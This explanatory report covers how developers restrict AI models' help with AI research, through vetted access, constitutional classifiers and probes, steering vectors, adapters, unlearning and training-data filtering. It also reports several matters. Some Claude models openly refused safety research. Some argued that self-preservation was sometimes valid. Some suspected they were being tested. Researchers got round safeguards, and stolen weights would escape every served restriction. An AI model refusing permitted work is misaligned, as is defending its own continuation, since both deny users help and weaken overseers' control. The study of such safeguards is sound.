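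An approved list works better for users Anthropic doesn't know, but Ready then has to ask Anthropic's permission to get the best help with a travel app. The list also changes what the restriction implies about everyone else. Will Brown, research lead at the AI company Prime Intellect, told Wired that Anthropic seemed to be saying "we don't trust anybody else to do AI research". Who should qualify for vetted access, and who would decide, are partly questions of fairness.

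Checking users doesn't stop other labs from using published research. Even if Anthropic is right to trust a university group that is developing a new optimiser, a careless lab could read the group's paper and use the optimiser the same day. This matters more if Anthropic wants to slow the whole field than if it only wants to keep hands-on engineering help from particular rivals.

A developer can combine the lines, for example by restricting only pretraining work that appears very large and comes from someone it hasn't approved. That would leave all five cases unrestricted, but also a rival doing small experiments under a false name. The third premise, that a developer can tell AI research apart from ordinary technical work, looks fairly strong for the infrastructure of very large training runs and for unusual chips, but weak for the ideas behind better models, because anyone can work on those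 at a scale that looks like a student project.

### Refusals of safety research

Safety researchers had trouble getting help from Claude before Anthropic introduced the restriction. In those cases the model itself refused, without any separate classifier.

The best evidence comes from Souly and colleagues, who placed four models in a simulated frontier lab: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. Each worked as a research assistant, while another model played its human colleagues and the computer system around it. The team tested whether the assistants would secretly sabotage safety research. It found no secret sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused openly.

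Each scenario paired a research goal with a task. Some goals concerned safety, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or less likely to report wrongdoing that hadn't happened. Others were ordinary improvements, such as better mathematics or fewer mistakes with software tools. The tasks, such as generating training data or summarising experiments, could serve either kind of goal. The scenarios also varied in whether the assistant was helping to change itself or another model, and whether it worked alone or with a user.

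The goal of the work affected refusals the most. Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 refused safety work much more often than ordinary improvements. Whether the assistant was changing itself had no overall effect. Opus 4.1 refused far less, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern.

Sometimes the models objected to the goal itself, arguing for instance that self-preservation was valid in some circumstances. At other times they said that an AI should not help train itself, or that a change to a production model was too important to make without human approval. Caution about self-training and production changes is reasonable, but a lab relying on these assistants would have got more help with improving its models' capabilities than with safety.

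The refusal rate is probably much lower in everyday research, because the team designed the safety goals to provoke unusual behaviour, drawing on what earlier versions of the models had done. The model playing the colleague also sometimes made a harmless task sound worse, for example by turning work on mathematics into solving pupils' homework for them. The assistants sometimes suspected a test, too. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it could reason before answering. The early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1% of cases, respectively.

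The problem also arose outside simulations. Besides the formatting request, the team describes a researcher who wanted to edit transcripts so that models would report being in real use when they were being tested. Sonnet 4.5 refused until the researcher added a file explaining why the work mattered, and the early Opus 4.5 refused even with the file.

Later models have largely stopped doing this. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a larger round of 297 scenarios in which Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused. So the earlier refusals were a fault that training could correct, not an unavoidable result of making a model cautious.

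Anthropic reported similar progress in Section 6.3.4 of the Fable 5 system card. Its test is simpler and uses single requests for coding help with a clear safety purpose. Mythos 5 refused less often than any other model the company had tested. Fable 5 refused slightly more often, but still less often than all the older models. Because the two models have the same weights, the extra refusals presumably come from Fable 5's safeguards.

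That result is reassuring about the model but probably reveals little about the restriction on AI research. Anthropic published the test on 9 June, while the restriction was still hidden, so counting refusals would not have detected the restriction. The list of revisions two days later mentions no new run of the test. A single coding request is also much easier to judge than a long session in which Claude reads an entire training project.

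The hidden limits also made some safety researchers very hesitant to use Fable 5 at all. The essay's author talked to many friends in the field, and almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the limits.

### Exempting safety research

The simplest exemption would apply to anyone who says the work is for safety, but a rival could easily say so too. Making the claim may even hurt honest researchers. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, a small experiment from 2025, gave four Claude and Gemini models 100 harmful questions with their context and asked for harmless paraphrases. Adding "for AI safety research" made some models refuse more often. The models are old and the task was narrow, but a classifier that treats talk of deception or misbehaviour as suspicious could make the same mistake.

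A developer could instead look at the work itself. This is difficult when different kinds of work use the same methods. In the simulated lab, for example, generating training data could make a model safer or better at mathematics. Results from one kind of work can also be useful in another. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer, grew partly out of safety research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful.

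Some safety research doesn't produce a better model. For example, a researcher who trains a small model to lie in order to test a lie detector gets a bad model and some evidence about how well the detector works. Much of the work on testing or monitoring models is similar. This is a reason to exempt research based on what it produces, but the research also produces working training code. A rival posing as a safety researcher could get the same code and replace the examples of lying with examples of good programming to train a more capable model.

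It may be more practical to leave whole activities unrestricted than to try to recognise safety research. If anyone can get help with fine-tuning small models, neither safety researchers nor Ready need an exemption. Anthropic's narrow definition comes close to this approach. But capability researchers get the same help, including those looking for new optimisers like Muon.

This solution doesn't cover safety research that needs the restricted infrastructure. One example is safety pretraining, which tries to make a model safer by changing what it learns in the first and largest stage of training. At full scale, it needs the same pipelines used to train any other frontier model. A request for help with those pipelines would look the same whoever sent it, so the developer would have to vet the researchers and trust them with help that could also be used to make a more capable model.

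## Restrictions applied while the model is running

A developer that serves its own model can restrict it without changing the stored weights. The developer can screen requests and answers with a classifier, rewrite a request before the model receives it, alter the model's internal calculations, or attach a small set of extra weights. The last three usually need a classifier too, because the developer wants to apply them only to certain requests.

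### Training a classifier

Anthropic's most detailed accounts of its classifiers concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its AI research classifier probably works similarly, but the company has published no comparable tests of it.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English about what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked list includes purifying restricted chemicals and the allowed list includes explaining school chemistry. A language model without safeguards then writes requests and answers covering each rule. The team translates, paraphrases and disguises these examples to add variety, mixes in other harmless material, and fine-tunes a language model as a classifier to tell harmful text from harmless text. The classifier blocks too much if the constitution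 leaves out the allowed list.

A constitution for AI research might block help with pretraining pipelines but allow help with fine-tuning a small model. To change what is blocked, the developer edits the rules, generates new examples and retrains the classifier. Anthropic did this with Fable 5's biology classifier, which Understanding AI found was so broad at launch that the question "What is protein?" triggered it. The revision took several weeks and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Part of that drop presumably came from allowing requests that Anthropic had initially blocked on purpose, so a classifier that was narrow from the start would have less room to improve.

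### Checking requests, answers and sessions

The 2025 system used one classifier to check the request and another to check the answer as the model wrote it. After every token, the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system cut the answer off.

Checking the request and the answer separately leaves a gap. A user can tell the model to call its reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looks like a recipe when read on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) closed this gap with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It took 50% more compute to run than the two separate classifiers it replaced.

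To save compute, the team added a lightweight classifier that screens everything and passes only suspicious material to the more compute-intensive one. The first classifier can raise many false alarms, because users notice them only if the second classifier also flags the material.

In the final version, the cheap classifier is a linear probe, which reuses numbers that the guarded model has already calculated. At each token the model produces a long list of such numbers, its activations. The probe multiplies each by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

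p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are learned, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The system averages scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word doesn't trigger it. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate language model with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations. Anthropic has since used a probe followed by a second stage in Claude Opus 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

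A classifier that reads one exchange or one conversation can miss a project spread over weeks, but developers can look for such projects afterwards. In May 2025 Anthropic described using more powerful classifiers offline, in addition to the ones that block requests in real time. Offline review comes too late to stop an answer, but it can lead to a ban. It probably matters more for AI research than for weapons, because help with a training run tends to come in hundreds of small steps, few of them suspicious alone, while a single answer about a toxin may be dangerous. Because Anthropic deletes most Fable traffic after 30 days, a review of stored requests could miss the early stages of a longer project.

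### The cost in refusals and computing

An early version of the 2025 system, built to catch as many attacks as possible, refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat site. Sharma and colleagues then added more harmless categories, reset the thresholds and used smaller classifiers. The new version refused an extra 0.38% of conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model when it covered only chemical weapons. The refusal rate was about 1.74% when it covered the original, wider set of weapons.

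In a month-long trial on real traffic, the 2026 system's probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic says the system adds roughly 1% to computing and that its refusal rate is 87% lower than the original system's.

The drop in refusals looks much smaller in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, where the previous generation of classifiers refused 0.073% of production traffic. By that measure, refusals fell by about a third. The 0.38% figure came from classifiers with different thresholds and a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. The reduction in computing is much clearer, since the new system needs only 3.5% as much as the previous generation. Screening every request for signs of AI research therefore takes little computing, and the main drawback of a restriction is its mistakes.

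### Base rates and the threshold

Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the requests it flags if restricted requests are rare. In a hypothetical set of 10 million requests, 1,000 are attempts to get help with a frontier model. The classifier catches 950 of these (95%) and wrongly flags about 2,000 of the other 9,999,000 (0.02%). It therefore flags about 2,950 requests, or 0.03% of traffic, and about two thirds of them are flagged wrongly.

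A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses how high that score must be to trigger a restriction. The table adds two other thresholds, again with invented error rates.

| Threshold | Targeted requests caught | Innocent requests flagged | Share of traffic flagged | Share of flags that are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 (70%) | 200 (0.002%) | 0.009% | 22% |
| Middle | 950 (95%) | 2,000 (0.02%) | 0.03% | 68% |
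| Low | 990 (99%) | 20,000 (0.2%) | 0.21% | 95% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 250 more targeted requests and flags 1,800 more innocent ones, about seven for each extra catch. Lowering it from middle to low catches only 40 more and flags another 450 innocent requests for each. A developer should choose the low threshold only if it thinks missing one targeted request is worse than flagging 450 innocent ones.

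Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks while staying within limits on false alarms, such as adding no more than half a percentage point on a collection of real multi-turn chats. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to flag many requests that it knew were probably harmless, an approach it calls a "safety margin". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that after researchers at Amazon got round the cybersecurity safeguards, the company trained a stricter classifier, which blocked their technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging.

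The share of traffic flagged in the middle row of the table matches Anthropic's June estimate for its hidden limits. That estimate was therefore compatible with most of the affected requests being innocent. The company's claim of very few false positives was too, because 2,000 in 10 million is very few.

These mistakes would affect some users more than others. Suppose that 100,000 of the innocent requests concern machine learning and that all 2,000 false flags are among them. Machine learning engineers would then have 2% of their requests flagged, while other users would have none flagged. If each request had an independent 2% chance of being flagged, a coding agent that sent 50 requests to complete a task would have a 64% chance of at least one flag. In practice, flags would probably cluster in certain projects, so fewer tasks would be affected, but some would be flagged repeatedly.

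The weapons classifiers show similar clustering. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions than for general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did.

### Blocking and fallback

Fallback costs innocent users less than blocking does, because they still get an answer, though a weaker one.

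Anthropic measured how much performance Fable 5 lost to its safeguards on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks. In 20.9% of attempts, a safeguard interrupted Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 without those safeguards and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 working alone.

If fallback caused the whole difference between Mythos 5 and Fable 5, each interrupted attempt lost about 18 points on average, over three times the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. Chance may explain some of this. Mythos 5 may also have been unusually strong at the interrupted tasks, or Opus may have done worse because it had to take over half-finished work. Anthropic doesn't say which safeguards triggered the fallbacks, and many were probably for cybersecurity. Still, an engineer doing harmless work may lose more from a fallback in the middle of a task than the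 gap between the two models' average scores.

### Rewriting the request

The other three methods are the ones Willison quotes from Anthropic's description of its hidden limits: prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

The developer might modify a prompt by adding an instruction to keep to textbook methods, or by removing details that would let the model tailor its advice to a particular cluster of chips. This requires almost no resources, and the developer can change the wording at any time.

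Prompting also tends to leave the model's writing intact, since following instructions is its normal task. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared prompting with methods that alter a model's activations, using two small Gemma models and eleven measures of side effects. Some of the other methods did better on particular measures, but none had a better overall balance between the intended effect and the damage. The task was to make the models express chosen concepts, which is easier than making a model somewhat worse at one technical skill.

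An added instruction can conflict with the user's own. If a user asks for the fastest possible code and the hidden instruction is to write ordinary code, the model may follow either one, or mention the conflict. The method also relies on the knowledge it is meant to withhold, because the model has to recognise which parts of a good answer to leave out.

### Steering vectors

Steering changes a model's activations directly. It relies on the assumption that a behaviour corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that moving the activations along that direction increases the behaviour and moving them the opposite way reduces it.

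*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes the usual way to find a direction. To weaken help with pretraining, a developer could collect several hundred requests about pretraining and several hundred about ordinary programming. It would run the model on both sets, record the activations at the last token of each request, and average them within each set. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector, v. While the model writes its answer, the developer subtracts a multiple of v from the activations in one or more layers:

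h' = h − αv

The number α sets how much of v is subtracted from the activations h. If h were (4, 1, 2) and v were (1, 0, 0), then α = 3 would give h − αv = (1, 1, 2), weakening whatever the first number represents. But if the first number had been 0, the same subtraction would have made it −3, which may be unlike anything that occurred in training. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and a direction found this way usually overlaps with other things the model uses.

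Another problem is that v may represent the topic of pretraining rather than skill at it, because requests about pretraining differ from ordinary programming requests in subject and vocabulary. Subtracting v could then make the model drift off the subject without making the training code it writes any slower. Comparing good and bad answers to the same requests would be better, but code can be good in many ways, and these need not share a direction.

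Experiments give little reason to expect that steering can withhold AI research ability without affecting other abilities. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering worked well on dispositions such as personality traits, but poorly on tasks that depend on knowledge, such as imitating public figures. AI research ability is much closer to knowledge than to personality. Steered answers also scored 49.3 for coherence, against about 88 for prompted ones. Making a model's answers incoherent would withhold its research ability, but users would notice immediately.

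Weaker steering does less damage but also has less effect. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a benchmark in which stronger steering steadily reduced instruction following for every method tested. *Don't Lose Focus* traces part of the loss to attention, the mechanism a model uses to pick out which earlier words matter for the next one. Steering can redirect attention to the wrong words, and preventing this improved the trade-off between effect and damage.

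A developer can test for side effects and choose a steering strength that keeps them small, but it may not test the right skills. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) selected settings that protected a chosen group of abilities, but these settings could still harm abilities outside the group. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tries to predict, before steering, which other behaviours will increase or decrease. Such predictions would help a developer decide what to test.

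Steering is also narrower in some models than in others. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered two models towards a particular task, using the vector for that task and other vectors of the same size. In a Llama model, the right vector had an effect of 0.824, while four others had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In a Qwen model, the right vector had an effect of 0.544, but three comparison vectors had slightly larger effects, from 0.612 to 0.665. A developer would therefore have to repeat its tests for each new model.

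The damage matters less if the developer steers only flagged requests, as Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% of traffic suggests it did. Even an imprecise vector would then leave a bank's payroll code unaffected. The side effects would reach only the users whom the classifier flagged, though in the invented example two thirds of them had done nothing wrong.

### Switchable adapters

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of extra weights and leaves the original ones alone. Anthropic did not say which kind it used. A common kind is the low-rank adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to one of the model's large matrices:

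W' = W + BA

If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 10,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 10,000 columns, so together they contain only 160,000 weights. To train A and B, the developer could pair requests about frontier models with deliberately mediocre answers, then adjust A and B, keeping W fixed, until the model tends to answer that way. The server can then include BA in its calculations for a flagged request and leave it out for the next one.

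An adapter can be more selective than a simple steering vector. Subtracting αv shifts the activations by the same amount on every input, whereas an adapter's change depends on the input, so its training can include examples of ordinary programming that it should leave unchanged. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* offers some indirect support for learned changes. On a benchmark that combined fluency, instruction following and the intended concept, a small learned edit to the activations, which was not an adapter, scored 0.543 out of 2, compared with 0.239 for a plain difference of averages.

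Adapters are slower to revise than prompts, because the developer has to prepare new examples and retrain whenever it changes the target. Training on mediocre answers may also weaken abilities the developer meant to leave alone. A model that learns to write inefficient code for distributed training could become worse at writing other distributed programs, since both kinds of code draw on the same habits.

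### Failures in Anthropic's prototypes

The only published account of how such methods affected Fable 5 is in Section 7.6 of its system card, on the model's welfare. Early prototypes of the hidden limits caused repeated reasoning failures, along with what Anthropic calls apparent distress. Anthropic compares the failures to the "answer thrashing" it had seen in Mythos Preview, in which a model keeps failing to write the answer it has settled on.

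Anthropic then monitored apparent distress by looking for outward signs in the text and by probing the model's activations. The version it launched caused no increase compared with the model without the limits. The company also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several objections in these interviews, and Anthropic says it had resolved the main ones by launch. Mythos 5 later preferred the visible fallback to the hidden limits, though it still had some concerns.

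The reasoning failures are a technical warning, regardless of one's views on the welfare of AI models. The prototypes were meant to give slightly worse help with one kind of work, but they sometimes failed to reason coherently. Anthropic doesn't say which method was responsible. It evidently fixed the most obvious symptom, but the card reports no test of how much AI research ability the launched version removed or how much it affected flagged users' other work.

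### Why these methods need a server

None of these restrictions protects an open-weight model, because whoever downloads the weights decides what to run alongside them. The classifier and the fallback model are separate programs that the user can choose not to run. The user can also delete the few lines of code that insert a prompt or steer the model, and leave out an adapter that comes as a separate file.

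Stealing a served model's weights also removes these restrictions. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, a thief would get the full model without any of Fable 5's classifiers. Anthropic wrote in the system card that a sophisticated, well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights. A state that stole the weights would also get the model's AI research ability.

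A developer could permanently add the adapter BA to the weight matrix W and publish only the combined matrix, so that users had no separate adapter to leave out. But the restriction would then apply to every request, including harmless ones, and it would have to withstand any further training by users.

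## Removing the ability from the model itself

A restriction built into the weights still applies when someone downloads or steals the model, but it weakens the model for every user. Some methods teach a finished model not to use an ability, and others prevent a model from learning the ability during training.

### Training a finished model to refuse or fail

The shallowest method is refusal training. The developer pairs restricted requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers, then fine-tunes the model to make these responses likelier. It minimises the average over many examples of

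L = −log p(refusal | restricted request) − log p(helpful answer | ordinary request)

Here p is the probability the model gives to a response. Each term is 0 when the model is certain to give the desired response and grows as that response becomes less likely. Without the second term, the model could get a low loss by refusing everything.

A model that refuses to write training code can still know how to write it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over largely unchanged abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes safety training in the same way. Refusal training also relies on the model to judge what is restricted, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged this poorly when it refused to help safety researchers.

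The developer could instead train the model to give mediocre answers, using the same loss with those answers in place of the refusals. A switchable adapter can be trained to do this too, but here the training changes the main weights.

O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar with false documents. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology texts related to weapons in two versions. One contained errors that a layperson would miss, and the other was so distorted that it kept bringing in high-school cell biology. The team mixed these texts into the last stage of pretraining and found no convincing benefit over leaving the real ones out. The false texts often raised the model's score on weapons-related questions. The team suspects that they made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better, and that errors invented separately for each document did not produce a coherent false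 belief.

Training a model on bad training code could backfire in the same way. Examples of slow distributed training code could still teach the model how to write distributed training code, because most of their lines are correct.

Even fine-tuning a model to copy one that never learned an ability might not remove that ability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it, so the fine-tuning had hidden the ability without erasing it.

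### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to damage the ability itself. The developer collects a "forget" set of texts showing what the model should lose and a "retain" set showing what it should keep. The simplest method, gradient difference, is ordinary training with the sign reversed for the forget set:

L = −L_forget + L_retain

Each term on the right measures how badly the model predicts one set of texts, so training makes its predictions worse on the forget text and keeps them good on the other set. A gentler method, maximum entropy, trains the model to treat every possible next token as equally likely when it reads forget text.

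In 2024 Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced a method that works on the model's activations instead of its predictions. They called it representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, and published it with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that overlaps with weapons work. Its loss has the form

L = average over forget text of ‖h − c·u‖² + α · average over retain text of ‖h − h₀‖²

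Here h is the list of activations at a chosen layer of the model being trained, and h₀ is the same list in a frozen copy of the original model. The direction u is chosen at random and then kept fixed, c sets how far along u the activations should go, and ‖·‖² adds up the squared differences between two lists. The first term pushes the activations for forget text towards a meaningless point, which leaves the later layers without useful information. The second term keeps the activations for retain text close to their original values, and α sets the weight of that term.

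Suppose each list has only two numbers. For a forget sentence, h starts at (4, 1) and the random target is (0, 6), so the first term is 16 + 25 = 41. The second term is 0 because the model hasn't changed yet. Training then moves h to (1, 5), which cuts the first term to 2, but it also moves a retain sentence from (2, 3) to (2, 2), which makes the squared difference there 1. With α = 10, the loss falls from 41 to 12, so training keeps the change despite the damage to the retain sentence. With α = 100, the loss would rise to 102, so a different change would be needed to lower it.

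RMU has trouble when forget text and retain text look alike to the model. In the extreme case, a request about a language model and a request about a weather simulation produce identical activations h₀. If the two sets are equally large, the loss is lowest at

h = (c·u + α·h₀) / (1 + α)

With α = 9, both requests end up a tenth of the way to the meaningless point, so the weather programmer is harmed exactly as much as the rival lab. Real requests are never quite identical, but many of the networking and numerical problems in AI research are close to problems in other fields.

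An experiment on arithmetic suggests that removing one skill can damage neighbouring ones. Lee and colleagues tried to remove multiplication and division from a small model while keeping addition and subtraction. After unlearning with RMU, the model got 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems right, but only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems. Maximum entropy unlearning did better, with 1.3% and 80% respectively.

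Collecting the forget set has become easier. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for the WMDP questions and texts, which needed experts. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) reports that texts written by a language model worked about as well as expert-curated ones across three subjects and three unlearning methods, and that varied texts made the unlearning more robust. A developer could therefore have its own model write thousands of pages about pretraining pipelines. It would be harder to write a retain set that covers all the ordinary programming the developer wants to protect.

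Researchers have rarely tried to make a model unlearn a skill. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most studies target specific data, and describes ToolDelete as the first framework for removing a skill. That skill was using a particular software tool, which is far narrower than AI research. Even for facts, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* reported in 2024 that none of the techniques it tested removed a significant fraction of the information.

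### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one

If unlearning leaves traces in the weights, the developer can start again with new weights. Lee and colleagues first unlearned an ability, then used the resulting model as the teacher for a new model of the same design with random starting weights. The new model learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. It picked up what the teacher still did well, but little of the suppressed ability, which barely showed in the teacher's outputs. Models put through this process to remove Korean or arithmetic were much slower to relearn it.

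Training from scratch uses a lot of computing, so the team also tested a compromise that damages the unlearned model and then repairs it:

new weights = (1 − m) · old weights + m · s · random noise

When m is 0, the weights don't change. When m and s are both 1, none of the old weights remain and the model starts from scratch. Settings in between save computing but leave more traces of the ability. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering needs a label for every document.

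The results were less impressive on Gemma-2-2B, a more realistic model from Google with about 2 billion weights. The team applied the method using the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. Resistance to relearning improved, but the average score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.88%. The team attributes the loss partly to a very short repair stage, which used text amounting to 0.015% of the original training data.

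This method would fit easily into existing practice, because many companies already distil smaller, cheaper models from large ones and could apply unlearning to the large model first. But the smaller model also inherits the large model's unintended weaknesses. If unlearning AI research has made the large model worse at distributed programming in general, customers get a smaller model with the same weakness.

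### Confining the ability to a removable part

A developer can also plan for removal before training begins. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to direct what a model learns about a subject into a chosen part of its weights, which the developer later deletes. The paper tested this on virology in a model with 700 million weights, using 20 tokens, including "influenza", "vaccine" and "DNA", to mark the subject. After deletion and some retraining on virology, the model's prediction error was still higher by 0.182 on weapons-related biology and by 0.032 on general educational text.

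Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed an improved version called selective gradient masking, in work involving Anthropic and its fellows programme. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of it for biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, the reserved part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. Training treated three kinds of text differently:

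- When the model read an article labelled as biology, only the reserved part learned from it.
- When it read an article that was clearly about something else, the team switched the reserved part off, so the rest of the model learned to manage without it.
- Articles without a clear label trained the whole model in the usual way.

At the end, the team set the reserved weights to zero.

They compared gradient masking with two filtered models, one trained without biology articles and the other also without articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. Gradient masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter. It kept more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences than the stricter filter, but less than the looser one. It needed about 5 or 6% more computing to reach the same general knowledge.

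The method also works well when some labels are missing, which would be valuable for AI research because much of the relevant text is scattered through ordinary code and forum posts. In a test with English and Spanish children's stories, the team left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The rest of the model learned only as much Spanish from it as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise in Spanish, it also does most of the learning from unlabelled Spanish text. The method may work less well for AI research, however, because a program for training a language model can look much like any other program, while Spanish looks very different from English.

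In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. They tested it on a model with 800 million weights, using 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer who serves the model can switch each module on or off for a particular user, so four modules give 16 possible versions from one training run. The developer can also delete the modules before publishing the weights.

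With its modules off, the model performed about as poorly on the restricted subjects as models trained without that data, and nearly as well as an ordinary model on everything else. The team scores each result as the share of normal training that would produce equally good predictions. With labels on only half the data, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, while filtering scored 0.85 because it let the unlabelled half through. GRAM's score was still as high as 0.60 because a model can predict much of a virology paper from general patterns in English.

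The gap between removed and retained subjects widened as Roland and colleagues increased the size of their models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, which is encouraging for still larger models. But they measured the models' predictions, not whether the models could complete tasks, and they don't know how the later training that turns a model into an assistant would affect the separation. Most importantly for AI research, they caution that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate an unwanted ability from a wanted one when the two overlap heavily.

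### Filtering the training data

The most thorough method is to leave the relevant text out of pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues did this in several models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 550 billion tokens. A language model extracted a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on weapons-related biology. The strong filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in the final stage. A looser version passed the flagged documents in the final stage to a second classifier and removed only 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

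The filtered models did no better than chance on the weapons-related questions when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They kept more of the ability on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but still did worse than the unfiltered model. The team found no noticeable loss on tests of common sense, reading and other academic subjects.

Filters remove some harmless material. According to Shilov and colleagues, the biology classifier in that study caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was relevant. That may be acceptable in biology, where the harmless material is mostly more biology. A filter for AI research that made similar mistakes would remove a lot of good code, which is among the most valuable text a developer has.

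In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) reduced this waste by filtering single tokens instead of whole documents. In a news story that mentions a disease, for example, the model might train on everything except the medical phrases. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, in models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly worse than normal on biology, with no visible loss in other subjects.

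Filtering can make refusal training work better, too. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline health questions and answer everything else. The model whose training data had a placeholder in place of each medical token declined health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one. They think its task was easier because it only had to recognise that a question was about something unfamiliar.

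Filtering becomes more effective as models grow, at least up to the 5 billion weights that Roland and colleagues tested. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a lot from the few examples that slip through, or from examples in a user's request. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies filtering in models of biological sequences, whose developers already leave some viruses out of the training data. *DETER* (2026) uses the excluded text during pretraining to make the model harder to fine-tune on that subject later.

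A practical drawback of filtering is that a company that discovers after pretraining that its filter was too broad has already used most of its computing budget. By comparison, Anthropic narrowed an overly broad biology classifier in several weeks. The company could train the missing material back in, which Rathi and Radford think would be reasonably efficient for the developer. But it would have to do that anyway if its own staff were to keep an internal model that is good at AI research.

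### Developers' attempts to limit cyber skills

No developer or research group appears to have published an attempt to remove AI research ability from a model's weights. The closest example is the small amount of extra training that Anthropic listed among its methods for Fable 5's hidden limits, but those limits applied only to flagged requests. Anthropic has, however, tried to limit cybersecurity skills, which, like AI research, depend heavily on programming.

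Anthropic said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" Claude Opus 4.7's cybersecurity capabilities during training, according to ITPro. The finished model was better overall than Opus 4.6 but only about as good at cybersecurity, according to thezvi's summary of the results in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. If general progress would normally have improved its cybersecurity skills too, the lack of improvement was a partial success. Only a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without these efforts would show how much they contributed.

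Anthropic deliberately left cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training. The model still improved substantially at them, and in a statement that Willison quotes, the company attributed this to the model's greater general ability. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at finding security flaws in software but remained far behind at turning them into working attacks. Anthropic also wrote that any cyber skills in Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, probably came from general ability.

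This is possibly because finding a flaw takes careful reading of code, which any good programming model learns, while building an attack takes practice at a specialised task. Mythos 5 is also the stronger model overall, so it might have led at exploitation whatever Anthropic had left out. But general strength alone doesn't easily explain why its lead was small at finding flaws and large at exploiting them.

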